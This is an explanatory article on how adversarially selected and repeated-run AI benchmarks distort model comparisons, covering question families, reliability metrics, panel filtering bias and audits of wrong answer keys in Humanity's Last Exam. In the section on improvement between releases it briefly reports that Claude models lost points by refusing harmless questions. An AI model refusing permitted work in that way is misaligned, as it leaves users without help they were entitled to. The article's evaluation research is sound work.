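Small errors in the edits can distort such comparisons. *FormInv* audited an older test called MathCheck and found that 4 of its 129 groups contained a rewording that changed the meaning. Removing those four groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. In *FormInv*'s own material, 47% of the automatic rewordings that changed connecting words were wrong. The researchers detected these errors with little effort by looking for cases where most of the models agreed with one another, since a faulty question affects all of them.

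### How Google built Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google built an exam that combines question families with repeated runs. They began with social media posts about embarrassing mistakes by new models, and from these and other sources they assembled a trial set of 500 questions. They sorted the questions into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects, reversing a sequence or recognizing that an event never happened.

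In May and June 2026, the researchers wrote new opening questions, called seeds, for each skill. At least one of five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) had to fail each seed at least once in four attempts. The task also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a failure had to look absurd for such a capable model.

The researchers then wrote four variants of each seed, changing names, the order of clauses or details of a picture. They kept a variant only if at least one model failed it, using an enlarged panel of seven that now included Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. This produced 315 complete families, or 1,575 questions.

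More than half of the families failed the checks. The researchers removed 64 because fewer than three of four people had solved the seed. They removed another 115 after an audit found ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, problems with automatic marking or variants that changed the task. They also dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, choosing one that the audit had flagged or that models answered easily. That left 544 questions, 316 of them with a picture.

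In one published family, the seed asks for the color of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants ask about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. All four questions test the same skill, but their pictures and answers differ. These edits go further than GSM-Symbolic's, so a failure on one variant might be due to a harder picture as well as to a lack of robustness.

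### What 18 models scored

Kelly and colleagues asked every question six times, without search or other tools. The top five models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right. The family score is stricter, requiring four right answers to each of the four questions, or 16 in all. On that score, the same models got between 80.5% and 92.4%.

The table gives results for nine of the 18 models at their highest reasoning effort. The last column shows what the family score would be if every answer had the same chance of being right, independently of the others.

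| Model | Single answers right (pass@1) | Four out of four on one question (pass^4) | All 16 answers in a family | All 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
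| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would score 0.978^16, or about 70%. It scored 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in fewer families than chance would produce.

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated on a small set of questions. If its errors had been independent across runs, its pass^4 on single questions would have been 0.978^4, or 91.5%, but it was 97.5%. Its pass@4 was only slightly higher, at 97.9%, so the model answered nearly all questions correctly every time and failed about 2% of them almost every time. With a pass^4 of 97.5%, if results on the four questions in a family were independent of one another, the family score would be 0.975^4, or 90.4%, two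 points below the actual score. Repeated failure on the same question therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between 70% and 92.4%.

Asking this model the same question again is unlikely to correct a mistake, but rewording the question might. Weaker models had more errors that appeared in some attempts but not others. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts, and the rest came from questions it answered correctly in only some attempts.

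This pattern complicates the researchers' conclusion that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks. They base it on family pass@4, which was 99.3% or higher for the top 12 models. But a model passes a family if even one of its 16 answers is right, so it can fail three of the four questions every time and still get full credit. For GPT-6.2 Astra, most of the remaining failures seem to come from specific questions that it can't answer, at least in that form.

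### Improvement between releases

On average, Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 49.7% of families, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 73.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra 92.4%. All four models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the researchers could not have chosen questions based on these models' failures. The models' answers may still have had a small influence, because the later audit used output from some of the tested models.

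Part of Claude's gain came from refusing fewer harmless questions. A refusal counts as a failure, and a single refusal makes a whole set of 16 answers fail. When Kelly and colleagues counted refusals and technical failures as correct, the score still rose 22 points, from 54.7% to 76.9%. This is good evidence that the newer model was more robust on these tasks.

The OpenAI comparison depends on how much the models reason. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 74.3% and the older GPT-6 Astra 80.9%, which reverses their order. The margins of error overlap, so the older model may not be better at that setting, but the newer model's nine-point advantage was clearly absent. The two models also reasoned for different lengths at low effort, averaging 14 and 65 tokens respectively. People who use a faster, cheaper setting may therefore not see an improvement that was measured only at the highest effort.

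### Reasoning helps less with pictures

Extra reasoning mostly made models more reliable on tasks they could already do sometimes. Claude Sonnet 5.5's family score rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at maximum effort, while its family pass@4 was close to 100% at both settings. Most of Gemini 3.6 Flash's gain came from a little reasoning. It scored 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort.

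The benefit of higher reasoning effort depended on the task. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematics and rule-following from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Across all 18 models, more reasoning raised the average score for counting objects in a picture by just 1.9 points. If a model misreads a picture, it can still get the wrong answer after careful reasoning. Two models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, gained nothing overall from higher effort.

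Errors in visual perception caused about 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). These figures come from Claude Fable 5.2's classification of the mistakes. When Gemini 4 Carbon classified them too, it attributed 72% to perception and assigned the same cause as Claude in 84% of cases. Of the wrong answers, 40% were off by one or had a single wrong element.

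The exam is thus largely a test of vision for the strongest models. The top nine had family scores of 83% to 97% on text questions and 64% to 89% on those with pictures, whereas people did best on vision. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.4 points lower with pictures than without, while the difference for GPT-6.2 Astra was 8.0 points. A rise in the overall score may therefore come more from better vision than from better handling of tricky wording.

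Models still fall for the older kind of trap, but these mistakes now make up only 8% of wrong answers on this exam. In these cases, a model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise, as the cowboy riddle and Hofstadter's nonsense questions were able to show.

### One bad variant in an otherwise easy family

When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly in all six runs. This was true of 61% to 85% of families with a failure, depending on the model. A model that lacked the underlying skill would probably have missed several questions in the family.

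Different models also tended to fail the same question. At least two models failed in 122 of the 136 families, and in 83 of these a single question accounted for half or more of the wrong answers. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that question, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined.

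The models may share a weakness that only some details trigger, which is the kind of weakness the families are meant to reveal. Or the variant may be harder than the others, or faulty. FormInv used agreement among models to find bad rewordings. Kelly and colleagues checked the spatial family by hand and found the task consistent and the answer unambiguous, which makes a fault less likely. They can't rule out a difference in difficulty, because the people in the study answered only the seeds. Seeds and variants were about equally hard for models on average, but an individual variant could still be harder than its seed.

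The missing human results also make the family scores hard to judge. People answered 90.8% of the final seeds correctly. If their errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only about 21% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, since people also repeat their mistakes, but nobody has measured it. A model that scores 92.4% may be more dependable on these tasks than a typical person working without tools.

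The researchers mention two other possible sources of bias. Google's Gemini generated most of the pictures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked all the answers. Neither seems to have given Google a large advantage, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first both overall and on questions with pictures. An audit by Claude Fable 5.2 found that only 3% of the answers marked wrong were possibly right or defensible.

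### ObviousBench and JaggedBench

ObviousBench covers similar ground with short questions that a careful person can solve directly. The tasks described in *Where obvious tasks still break language models* include counting characters, changing spellings, putting items in order and understanding negation. Fixed rules grade the answers, which avoids the mistakes a model might make as a grader. Correctness and format are scored separately, so a model that gives the right number but adds an unwanted sentence loses points only for format. This prevents an improvement in following instructions from looking like an improvement in counting.

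JaggedBench (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a model's weak points and measures whether its reasoning holds up when a problem changes. Kelly and colleagues group it with tests that mostly alter difficult problems, such as competition mathematics, whereas their own exam alters easy ones. FormInv's results suggest that both kinds of test are needed, since a model's consistency at one difficulty level may not carry over to another.

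### Agents become accurate faster than they become consistent

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a database or a web browser. One mistake can ruin the whole task, so consistency matters even more than it does for single questions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months on two sets of agent tasks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

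They define reliability as the average of three scores. Consistency measures whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same. Robustness measures how much accuracy an agent keeps when a tool fails, when data arrive in a different format, or when a user says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. The robustness tests imitate everyday variation and are not designed to make an agent fail, so they are milder than adversarial questions.

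The formulas partly explain why reliability can lag behind accuracy. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the consistency of its outcomes is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets a consistency score of 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. If an agent's success rate on every task rose from 10% to 90%, its consistency score would be 0.64 both before and after. The robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, so an agent that falls from 80% to 72% gets the same 0.9 as one that falls from 40% to 36%.

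Rabanser and colleagues designed the measures this way to separate reliability from capability, which pass^k does not do. If attempts are independent, the pass^4 of the agent whose success rate rose from 10% to 90% would rise from almost zero to about 66%. The slow progress of agents is therefore compatible with the rapid rise in scores on Humanity's First Exam. Newer models can be right far more often, and so pass longer runs without a mistake, even if their remaining failures are as hard to predict as before.

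## How selecting questions by one model's failures distorts comparisons

Selecting test questions by a model's mistakes also causes a problem when the model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Some of the questions it failed are beyond its ability, and others it got wrong by chance. A test made of both is harder for that model than for an equally good one that wasn't used to select the questions.

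### Two equally good models

Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of a pool of 1,000 questions correctly. A always fails 100 of the questions. It has a one-in-nine chance of failing each of the other 900, so it fails about 100 of those in a typical run. A tester runs A once and keeps the 200 questions it failed.

A scores 0% on these questions because of how the tester chose them. When the tester runs A again, A fails the same 100 hard questions but gets about 89 of the other 100 right, for a score of 44%. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B gets 80% of the kept questions right, the same as in the whole pool. B then scores 36 points higher than A, even though the two models are equally good.

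The rise from 0% to 44% can also be mistaken for progress. A developer could release A again under a new name and report a gain of 44 points. A better successor would also get much of this increase just from how the questions were selected, so the fair baseline for its improvement is A's score on a fresh run, not the 0% that the selection guaranteed.

A's score also depends on how many times the tester runs it on each question and how many failures the tester requires to keep the question. If the tester keeps only questions that A fails four times in a row, almost all of them are the 100 hard ones, and A scores close to 0% on every later run. If one failure in four tries is enough, the tester keeps about 438 questions and A scores 69%. B scores 80% in both cases.

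The gap shrinks when the two models share errors:

B's score on the kept questions = 1 − P(both models fail) / P(A fails)

If the models' errors are unrelated, both fail 4% of the pool, so B scores 1 − 4/20, or 80%. The table covers the case where B, like A, has 100 questions it always fails, some of which A also always fails. The second column gives the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, which *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calls joint failure.

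| A's hard questions that B also always fails | Joint failure | B's score | A's score on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance overlap) | 11% | 80% | 44% |
| 50% | 22% | 64% | 44% |
| 100% | 38% | 44% | 44% |

With complete overlap the models tie, as they should, but at 44%, far below what either can do on the whole pool.

Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure doesn't measure how often they failed the same questions, but it suggests that many of their mistakes have a common cause. A test built on A's failures therefore tends to penalize models closely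 related to A as well, and to favor models that make different mistakes.

### A randomized study of question writers

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA (another model of the period), or questions with no model involved. Everyone drew on the same short Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions about each, and received the same base pay. The first two groups earned an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled their model. The study cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

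The researchers mainly wanted to know whether training on adversarial questions makes a model more robust. They trained one copy of RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BERT and another on the same number of ordinary questions. On the questions from *Beat the AI* that writers had aimed at RoBERTa, the first copy gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time and the second 12.8%. But the first copy did worse than the second on 11 of 12 other question sets. The exception was DROP, whose questions were also written against a model. A model can therefore score higher on adversarial questions because it was trained on similar ones, even as it gets worse on other questions.

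Kaushik and colleagues also tested BERT and RoBERTa on a random sample of all the questions aimed at BERT, and on a separate set of those that had succeeded in fooling it. On the random sample, BERT gave exactly the right answer 29.6% of the time and RoBERTa, with the same training, 28.6%. On the successful questions, BERT scored 0%, because they were chosen for its failures, and RoBERTa scored 7.3%. Selection had separated two nearly equal models, though by much less than in the example of A and B, because RoBERTa failed most of the same questions. When partly correct answers earned credit, the difference almost disappeared, with scores of 17.1 and 16.7.

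The study also contains an apparent case of false progress. When the researchers retrained BERT on about half of its original data, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.3% to 66.1%, but its accuracy on the questions that had fooled the original model rose from 0% to 8.4%. In the published table, a copy of ELECTRA retrained in the same way has the same 8.4% and five other scores identical to BERT's, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error. The retrained BERT in *Beat the AI* provides independent evidence of the same effect, because it correctly answered a fifth of the questions the original had failed.

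Selection changed the subject matter as well. The table counts questions by their opening word in three sets of equal size.

| Opening word | No model involved | All attempts to fool BERT | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |

Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was already good with dates and people, so workers learned to ask about other things. The researchers had assigned workers at random, so the model's presence must account for the difference in what workers asked about. Someone who saw only the successful questions would learn little about how well BERT handled dates.

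### Filtering with 18 different adversary models

Writing questions by hand against many models would be expensive, but a program can filter an existing set against any number of them. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. The models included versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and the stronger DeBERTa, and the largest had 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The researchers filtered two sets of natural language inference questions, MNLI and SNLI, and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

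Their filter was an adapted version of an algorithm called AFLite, which works as follows:

1. Train the adversary model briefly, then use it to turn every question into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Train many simple classifiers, each on a different random portion of the training questions, to predict the right answer from those numbers alone.
3. Calculate each question's predictability, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions.
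4. Remove the questions whose predictability reaches a set threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a round removes only a few questions.

The researchers filtered the test questions but never trained the classifiers on them. They then scored fully trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining test questions and averaged the results over several runs.

Filtering made the tests much harder. The first round alone usually removed more than half of the questions. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa. Guessing would give about 33%. Stronger adversaries generally left harder questions, whichever model took the test. Scores dropped less on the everyday-situation questions, where most models stayed well above chance.

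The models ranked differently by score for each adversary, even when Phang and colleagues ignored the cases in which a model faced questions filtered with its own base model. The harm was greatest in those cases. Nearly every model fell several places out of 18, except the weakest, which had little or no room to fall, and none rose. The handicap carried over from one copy of a model to another, even though the copies that took the test were trained separately from those that did the filtering.

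The filter also tended to keep questions whose labels people had disagreed on. Five people had labeled each MNLI and SNLI question, and the original researchers had accepted a label if at least three agreed. The stronger the adversary, the less the labelers agreed on the questions that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. In any of these cases, the ranking of models came to depend on the questions with the least certain answers.

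A smaller check on questions written by people gave similar results. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored at about chance, the largest DeBERTa models scored above it, and RoBERTa, the adversary in both rounds, scored markedly below it. The researchers drew no firm conclusion about questions written by people because only two of their 18 models were adversaries.

### Chance or bias in the rankings?

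Phang and colleagues offered two explanations for the unstable ranking. Filtering might favor some models over others, or it might push all their scores so close to chance that luck decided the order. On the hardest versions of MNLI, every score was between 35% and 45%, so a few answers could move a model several places.

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) examined these explanations using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. MMLU-Pro excludes questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and people then reviewed the rest. Li compared scores on the MMLU questions that survived with scores on all of MMLU. The five filter models with usable records scored 1.68 points lower on the surviving questions than other systems of similar overall accuracy. The penalty was 5.36 points for Llama-2-13b and about one point for Mistral-7B,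 while Yi-6B did slightly better than expected.

Li then checked 2,775 pairs of systems and found that 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 on random selections of the same size. But most of the changes involved systems that scored close to what guessing would give. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than random selection would produce. Chance therefore seems to explain many of the changes.

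Bias explained part of this. When Li added 79 systems that other developers had built from the filter models, 36 pairs of systems changed order too clearly to be chance. In all 36, the system that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2, which had supplied four of the eight filter models. These descendants had not themselves been used to select questions. Most of the models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the human review may have contributed to the pattern, so the figures don't carry over directly to current tests.

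### What a low score can mean

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that collecting questions current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. They consider a test valid if a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a model is better at the task. Selecting questions by one model's failures undermines this evidence in two ways. It can remove every question that depends on a skill the adversary has mastered, so a new model that lacks the skill loses no points. It also rewards a model for making different mistakes from the adversary's, even if it makes just as many, as model B does.

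Bowman and Dahl feared that developers would pursue this advantage, for instance by avoiding any training data that the adversary had used. Testers can also bias a comparison deliberately. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) reworded MMLU questions to target particular models without changing the questions' meaning, and found that this could materially change the rankings.

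In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) discussed the error of making models look less capable than they are. A model will score zero on a test made only of its own mistakes, however good it is. The same is true of people. A careful reader will sometimes disagree with the majority about an ambiguous sentence, and would score 0% on a test made only of those sentences. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of capability, but left open whether they can still rank models fairly.

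Researchers nonetheless cited them as if they were ordinary scores. Bowman found a paper that used results from Adversarial NLI to say that language models ignore negation, without mentioning that writers had chosen the statements to defeat a model. Others cited the distracting-sentence experiment of 2017 as evidence about current systems. The best system in that experiment had an F1 score of 39 with the added sentences, but by 2019 a newer one had reached 69. Bowman worried that such claims make researchers less credible to companies that can see their systems working, and leave society less prepared for more capable systems. He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was meant to trick it or a similar model.

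Kiela and colleagues defended adversarial testing by arguing that the worst case matters more than the average when people rely on a system for something critical. They also thought that standard tests overstate what models can do. The arithmetic supports their argument when failures are rare. Suppose a model makes a certain kind of mistake on one question in 1,000. A random test of 500 questions has about a 61% chance of missing it, but a service that answers a million questions a day will make the mistake about a thousand times a day.

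Ordinary tests also become more expensive as models improve. Bowman and Dahl calculated that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimated that 500,000 simple questions with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. Filtering out the easy questions avoids much of that expense.

A set of questions chosen because a model failed them can't show whether it makes that kind of mistake once in ten questions or once in 1,000. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that adversarial questions may overemphasize rare events, and that writers may concentrate on a few quirks of one model. If a single failure would be disastrous, knowing that it can happen may be enough reason not to use a model. But choosing between two models that both make mistakes requires knowing how often each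 one does, and measuring that requires questions similar to those the models will receive.

### Using several adversary models

Phang and colleagues suggested filtering with a varied group of models so that the disadvantage doesn't fall entirely on one model. Kiela and colleagues did something similar on Dynabench, where the fourth round of inference questions used two adversaries with different designs.

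Li worked out what a panel does to its own members. Suppose the panel keeps a question when fewer than half of its members answer correctly. Replacing one member with an outside model changes the result only when the other votes leave the question on the borderline and the two models disagree. With the member voting, the borderline questions it failed stay in, and the ones it passed go out. If the outsider votes instead, the member's score on the kept questions rises by

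gain = [e × s + l × (1 − s)] / n

where n is the number of questions kept when the member votes, e is how many of those the outsider's vote would remove, l is how many others it would bring in, and s is the member's score on the new set. None of these terms can be negative, so a model's own vote can never raise its score, provided that the answers used for voting are also the ones scored. For a panel consisting only of model A, replaced by an unrelated model B, n is 200, e and l are both 160, and s is 0.8. The gain is 80 points, which takes A from 0% to 80%.

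The penalty shrinks as the panel grows. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, Li simulated random panels and found that a member lost an average of 4.07 points with eight models and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, the loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. About a third of the BigCodeBench loss remained when the members did the same tasks in a different format, giving new answers that had played no part in the vote. That third presumably reflects real weaknesses in the members, since bad luck with one particular answer can't explain it.

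A panel also needs models from different families. When four of eight members came from one family, such as Llama or Qwen, other models from that family lost an average of 0.66 points on BigCodeBench. This effect is small, but models near the top of a leaderboard often differ by less.

Actual panels are much smaller than 64 or 96, so the rule for combining the models' results matters. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that assist scientists, discards a multiple-choice question only if GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answer it correctly. In the example, applying this rule to A and an unrelated model of equal skill would keep 360 questions, and A would score 64% on a fresh run instead of 44%. Keeping only the questions that both models failed would leave 40 questions, and A would still score 44%. Humanity's Last Exam accepted a written-answer question only if every screening model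 failed it, so the exam resembles the stricter case. The stricter rule treats the screening models roughly equally but puts them all at a disadvantage against models that weren't used for screening.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026) filters groups of related tasks instead of single tasks. It began with 599 tasks that leading models did well on, and kept the ten groups whose 16 hardest tasks had the lowest average scores from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One unlucky answer has little effect on an average over 16 tasks, so luck affects the selection less. The three models could still be at a disadvantage if they share a weakness that others lack.

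### Testing only later or unrelated models

Another solution is to leave the adversary models out of the comparison. Phang and colleagues advised against judging a test's difficulty by its adversary's score. Kelly and colleagues note that 16 of the 18 models in Humanity's First Exam came out after the questions were complete.

Later models can still inherit weaknesses, as the descendants of Llama 2 did. Google and Anthropic each supplied three of the seven models that screened Humanity's First Exam, and OpenAI supplied one, so the screening could have slightly favored OpenAI's later models. If the effect is as small as the 0.66 points in Li's simulation, it can't explain gaps of ten points or more between companies, but nobody has measured it for this exam.

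This effect is hard to measure when the companies that supply the filter models also make the best models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept harmful requests that models from at least two of five families had refused. This selection should help the filter families, because refusing is the right response. Models from those families did score higher, but the paper attributes this to the strength of Claude and GPT. It is more informative to compare a filter model with models from the same family that weren't used for filtering, since they are closer in quality.

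Researchers can also check for this distortion by building a test twice with different models. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which uses language models to create tests of secure programming, made 40 alternative scenarios with an entirely different set of models. The tested models ranked almost identically on the two versions, with a correlation above 0.9, and none had a systematic advantage on the scenarios it had helped create. This result is encouraging, but it does not settle whether adversarial sets distort comparisons, because these models wrote the scenarios and were not used to select them by failure.

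Questions can be filtered with a model that is not among those being compared. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) applied AFLite to TruthfulQA, a test that asks models to tell true answers from common misconceptions, using a separate program that only converts text into numbers. Across the settings tested, the correlation measuring how well the model ranking held up was between 0.91 and 0.98, far better than the unstable rankings of 2021. But AFLite left more superficial clues to the right answer than a method that looked for those clues directly. With 476 pairs of answers remaining, a program that used only such clues could tell true from false with a score of 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after the targeted method, where 0.5 is chance.

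### Keeping unfiltered control questions

The most direct check is to set aside a random sample of questions before filtering and give it to every model. A and B would both score 80% on such a sample, which would show that the 36-point gap came from the selection. The same check worked for BERT and RoBERTa, which scored only a point apart on the random sample of attempts to fool BERT.

A tester who saves the removed questions can go further and work out each model's score on the whole pool. A gets 44% of the kept questions right on a fresh run but 89% of the removed ones, since it had already shown that it could answer those. The kept questions make up a fifth of the pool:

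A's score on the pool = 0.2 × 44% + 0.8 × 89% = 80%

B scores 80% on both parts, so it scores 80% overall. The filtered questions still show where A fails, but the removed ones are needed to show how often it fails overall. Li recommends that test makers name the panel's members, state the voting rule, and keep every model's answer to every candidate question. With those records and the removed questions, other researchers could repeat the calculation for models that did not exist when the test was made.

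## Wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and human baselines

The calculations for models A and B assumed that every question had a correct reference answer. Real collections contain some wrong reference answers, and keeping only the questions that a model fails increases their proportion. A model that gives the true answer to one of these questions is marked wrong, so the question stays in the set.

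### How a strong adversary model collects wrong keys

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 candidate questions, or 3%, have a wrong answer in the key. A tester keeps only the questions that an adversary model appears to fail. If the model correctly answers 90% of the 970 sound questions, it fails 97 of them. It also appears to fail the other 30, because its answers will rarely match the particular mistakes in the key. Wrongly keyed questions then make up 30 of the 127 that remain, or about 24%. With a model that answers 98% of the sound questions, they make up about 61%. In general:

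wrongly keyed share = w / [w + (1 − w) × (1 − a)]

Here w is the share of candidates with wrong keys and a is the adversary's accuracy on sound questions.

| Adversary's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Wrongly keyed questions kept | Wrongly keyed share | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 194 | 30 | 13% | 87% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% | 76% |
| 98% | 19 | 30 | 61% | 39% |

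The number of bad questions stays the same, but a stronger adversary model leaves fewer good ones. Once the adversary's accuracy passes about 97%, the set contains more errors in the answer key than errors by the adversary. A later model that made no mistakes would score 39% on the last set.

Human review helps, but reviewers have to catch a larger share of the wrong keys as models improve. If they catch 24 of the 30 wrong keys, the set built with the 98% model still has 6 among about 25 questions, or 24%. When the model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, reviewers therefore have to catch four out of five wrong keys just to keep the set as clean as before. This arithmetic fits two published results. In Adversarial NLI, people confirmed a smaller share of the apparent errors once the model had improved, and Phang and colleagues found that labelers disagreed more on the questions that stronger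 filters left.

The same tendency makes a model's failures a good place to look for mistakes in the test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high school exam. One key listed three sampling methods in the wrong order.

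For the Leipzig mathematics set, Stump and colleagues similarly sent every question that no model had solved back to its author for another review. Contributors had already found some mistakes while writing out their solutions or reading the models' replies. By September 2026, models had solved all but one of the 100 questions. This is good evidence that the answer keys are mostly right, since a model would seldom reproduce a mathematician's mistake by accident.

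### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was especially vulnerable to this problem because several strong models had to answer each question incorrectly, and reviewers did not have to verify every answer. The instructions from Phan and colleagues allowed reviewers three to five minutes per review. Several groups have since estimated how many questions are faulty.

| Who checked | Questions | What they counted | Share |
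|---|---|---|---|
| The exam's makers | Sample of 200, all subjects | Experts still disagreed with the key | 15.4% |
| The exam's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed after several reviews | About 18% |
| The exam's makers | The same subset | At least one expert disagreed | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | Answer wrong or misleading | About 29% |
| Physicists and colleagues | 99 physics questions | Reference answer wrong or unphysical | 16% |

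*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes two audits of its own questions. The organizers recruited students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full. The student, the question's author and the organizers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organizers used the results to find and fix similar questions, such as those that depended on rounded numbers, then repeated the audit on 200 others. The sample size gives the final estimate of 15.4% a margin of error of about five points either way.

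FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI tools for science, compared the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and then released a smaller, vetted set of questions. The exam's makers replied that one reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that supports an answer, and that their own estimate of the error rate in these subjects rose from 18% to 25% when a single objection was enough to count an answer as wrong. They also argued that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments.

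The first point is a good reason to use several reviewers. The last is less reassuring, because if an answer rests on laboratory experience that nobody else can check, a model's failure to give it is hard to interpret, even if the contributor is right.

The physics figure comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers needed reliable questions for an experiment on whether models can find errors in written reasoning. They began with 228 questions on physics and related subjects and removed those with images, multiple-choice options or little reasoning. Of the 99 that remained, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible.

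They also dropped 11 questions as badly posed. Three described imaginary universes with rules too loose to give a single answer. Another, on metal fatigue, depended on the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a model that used it would be marked wrong despite sound reasoning. Allowing for overlap, at least 25 of the 99 questions had a wrong answer or a serious flaw. The 99 were not a random sample, but the checkers knew the subject and worked through the questions closely.

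### A corrected version and what it did to scores

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, rechecked all 2,500 HLE questions in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times to reveal conflicts with the answer key. Internal reviewers then passed 668 questions unchanged. For another 1,143, two expert teams separately proposed corrections and a final group of experts settled on one version. Nobody involved could establish whether the remaining 689 were valid.

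Only 27% passed unchanged, but fewer than 73% had wrong keys, because many corrections affected only the explanation, which isn't scored, and some of the uncertain questions may be perfectly good. One question with a wrong key was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when both are the same model. The key gave "less than 1" because computer chips introduce small numerical differences, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

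Zhai and colleagues ran models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer the corrections changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
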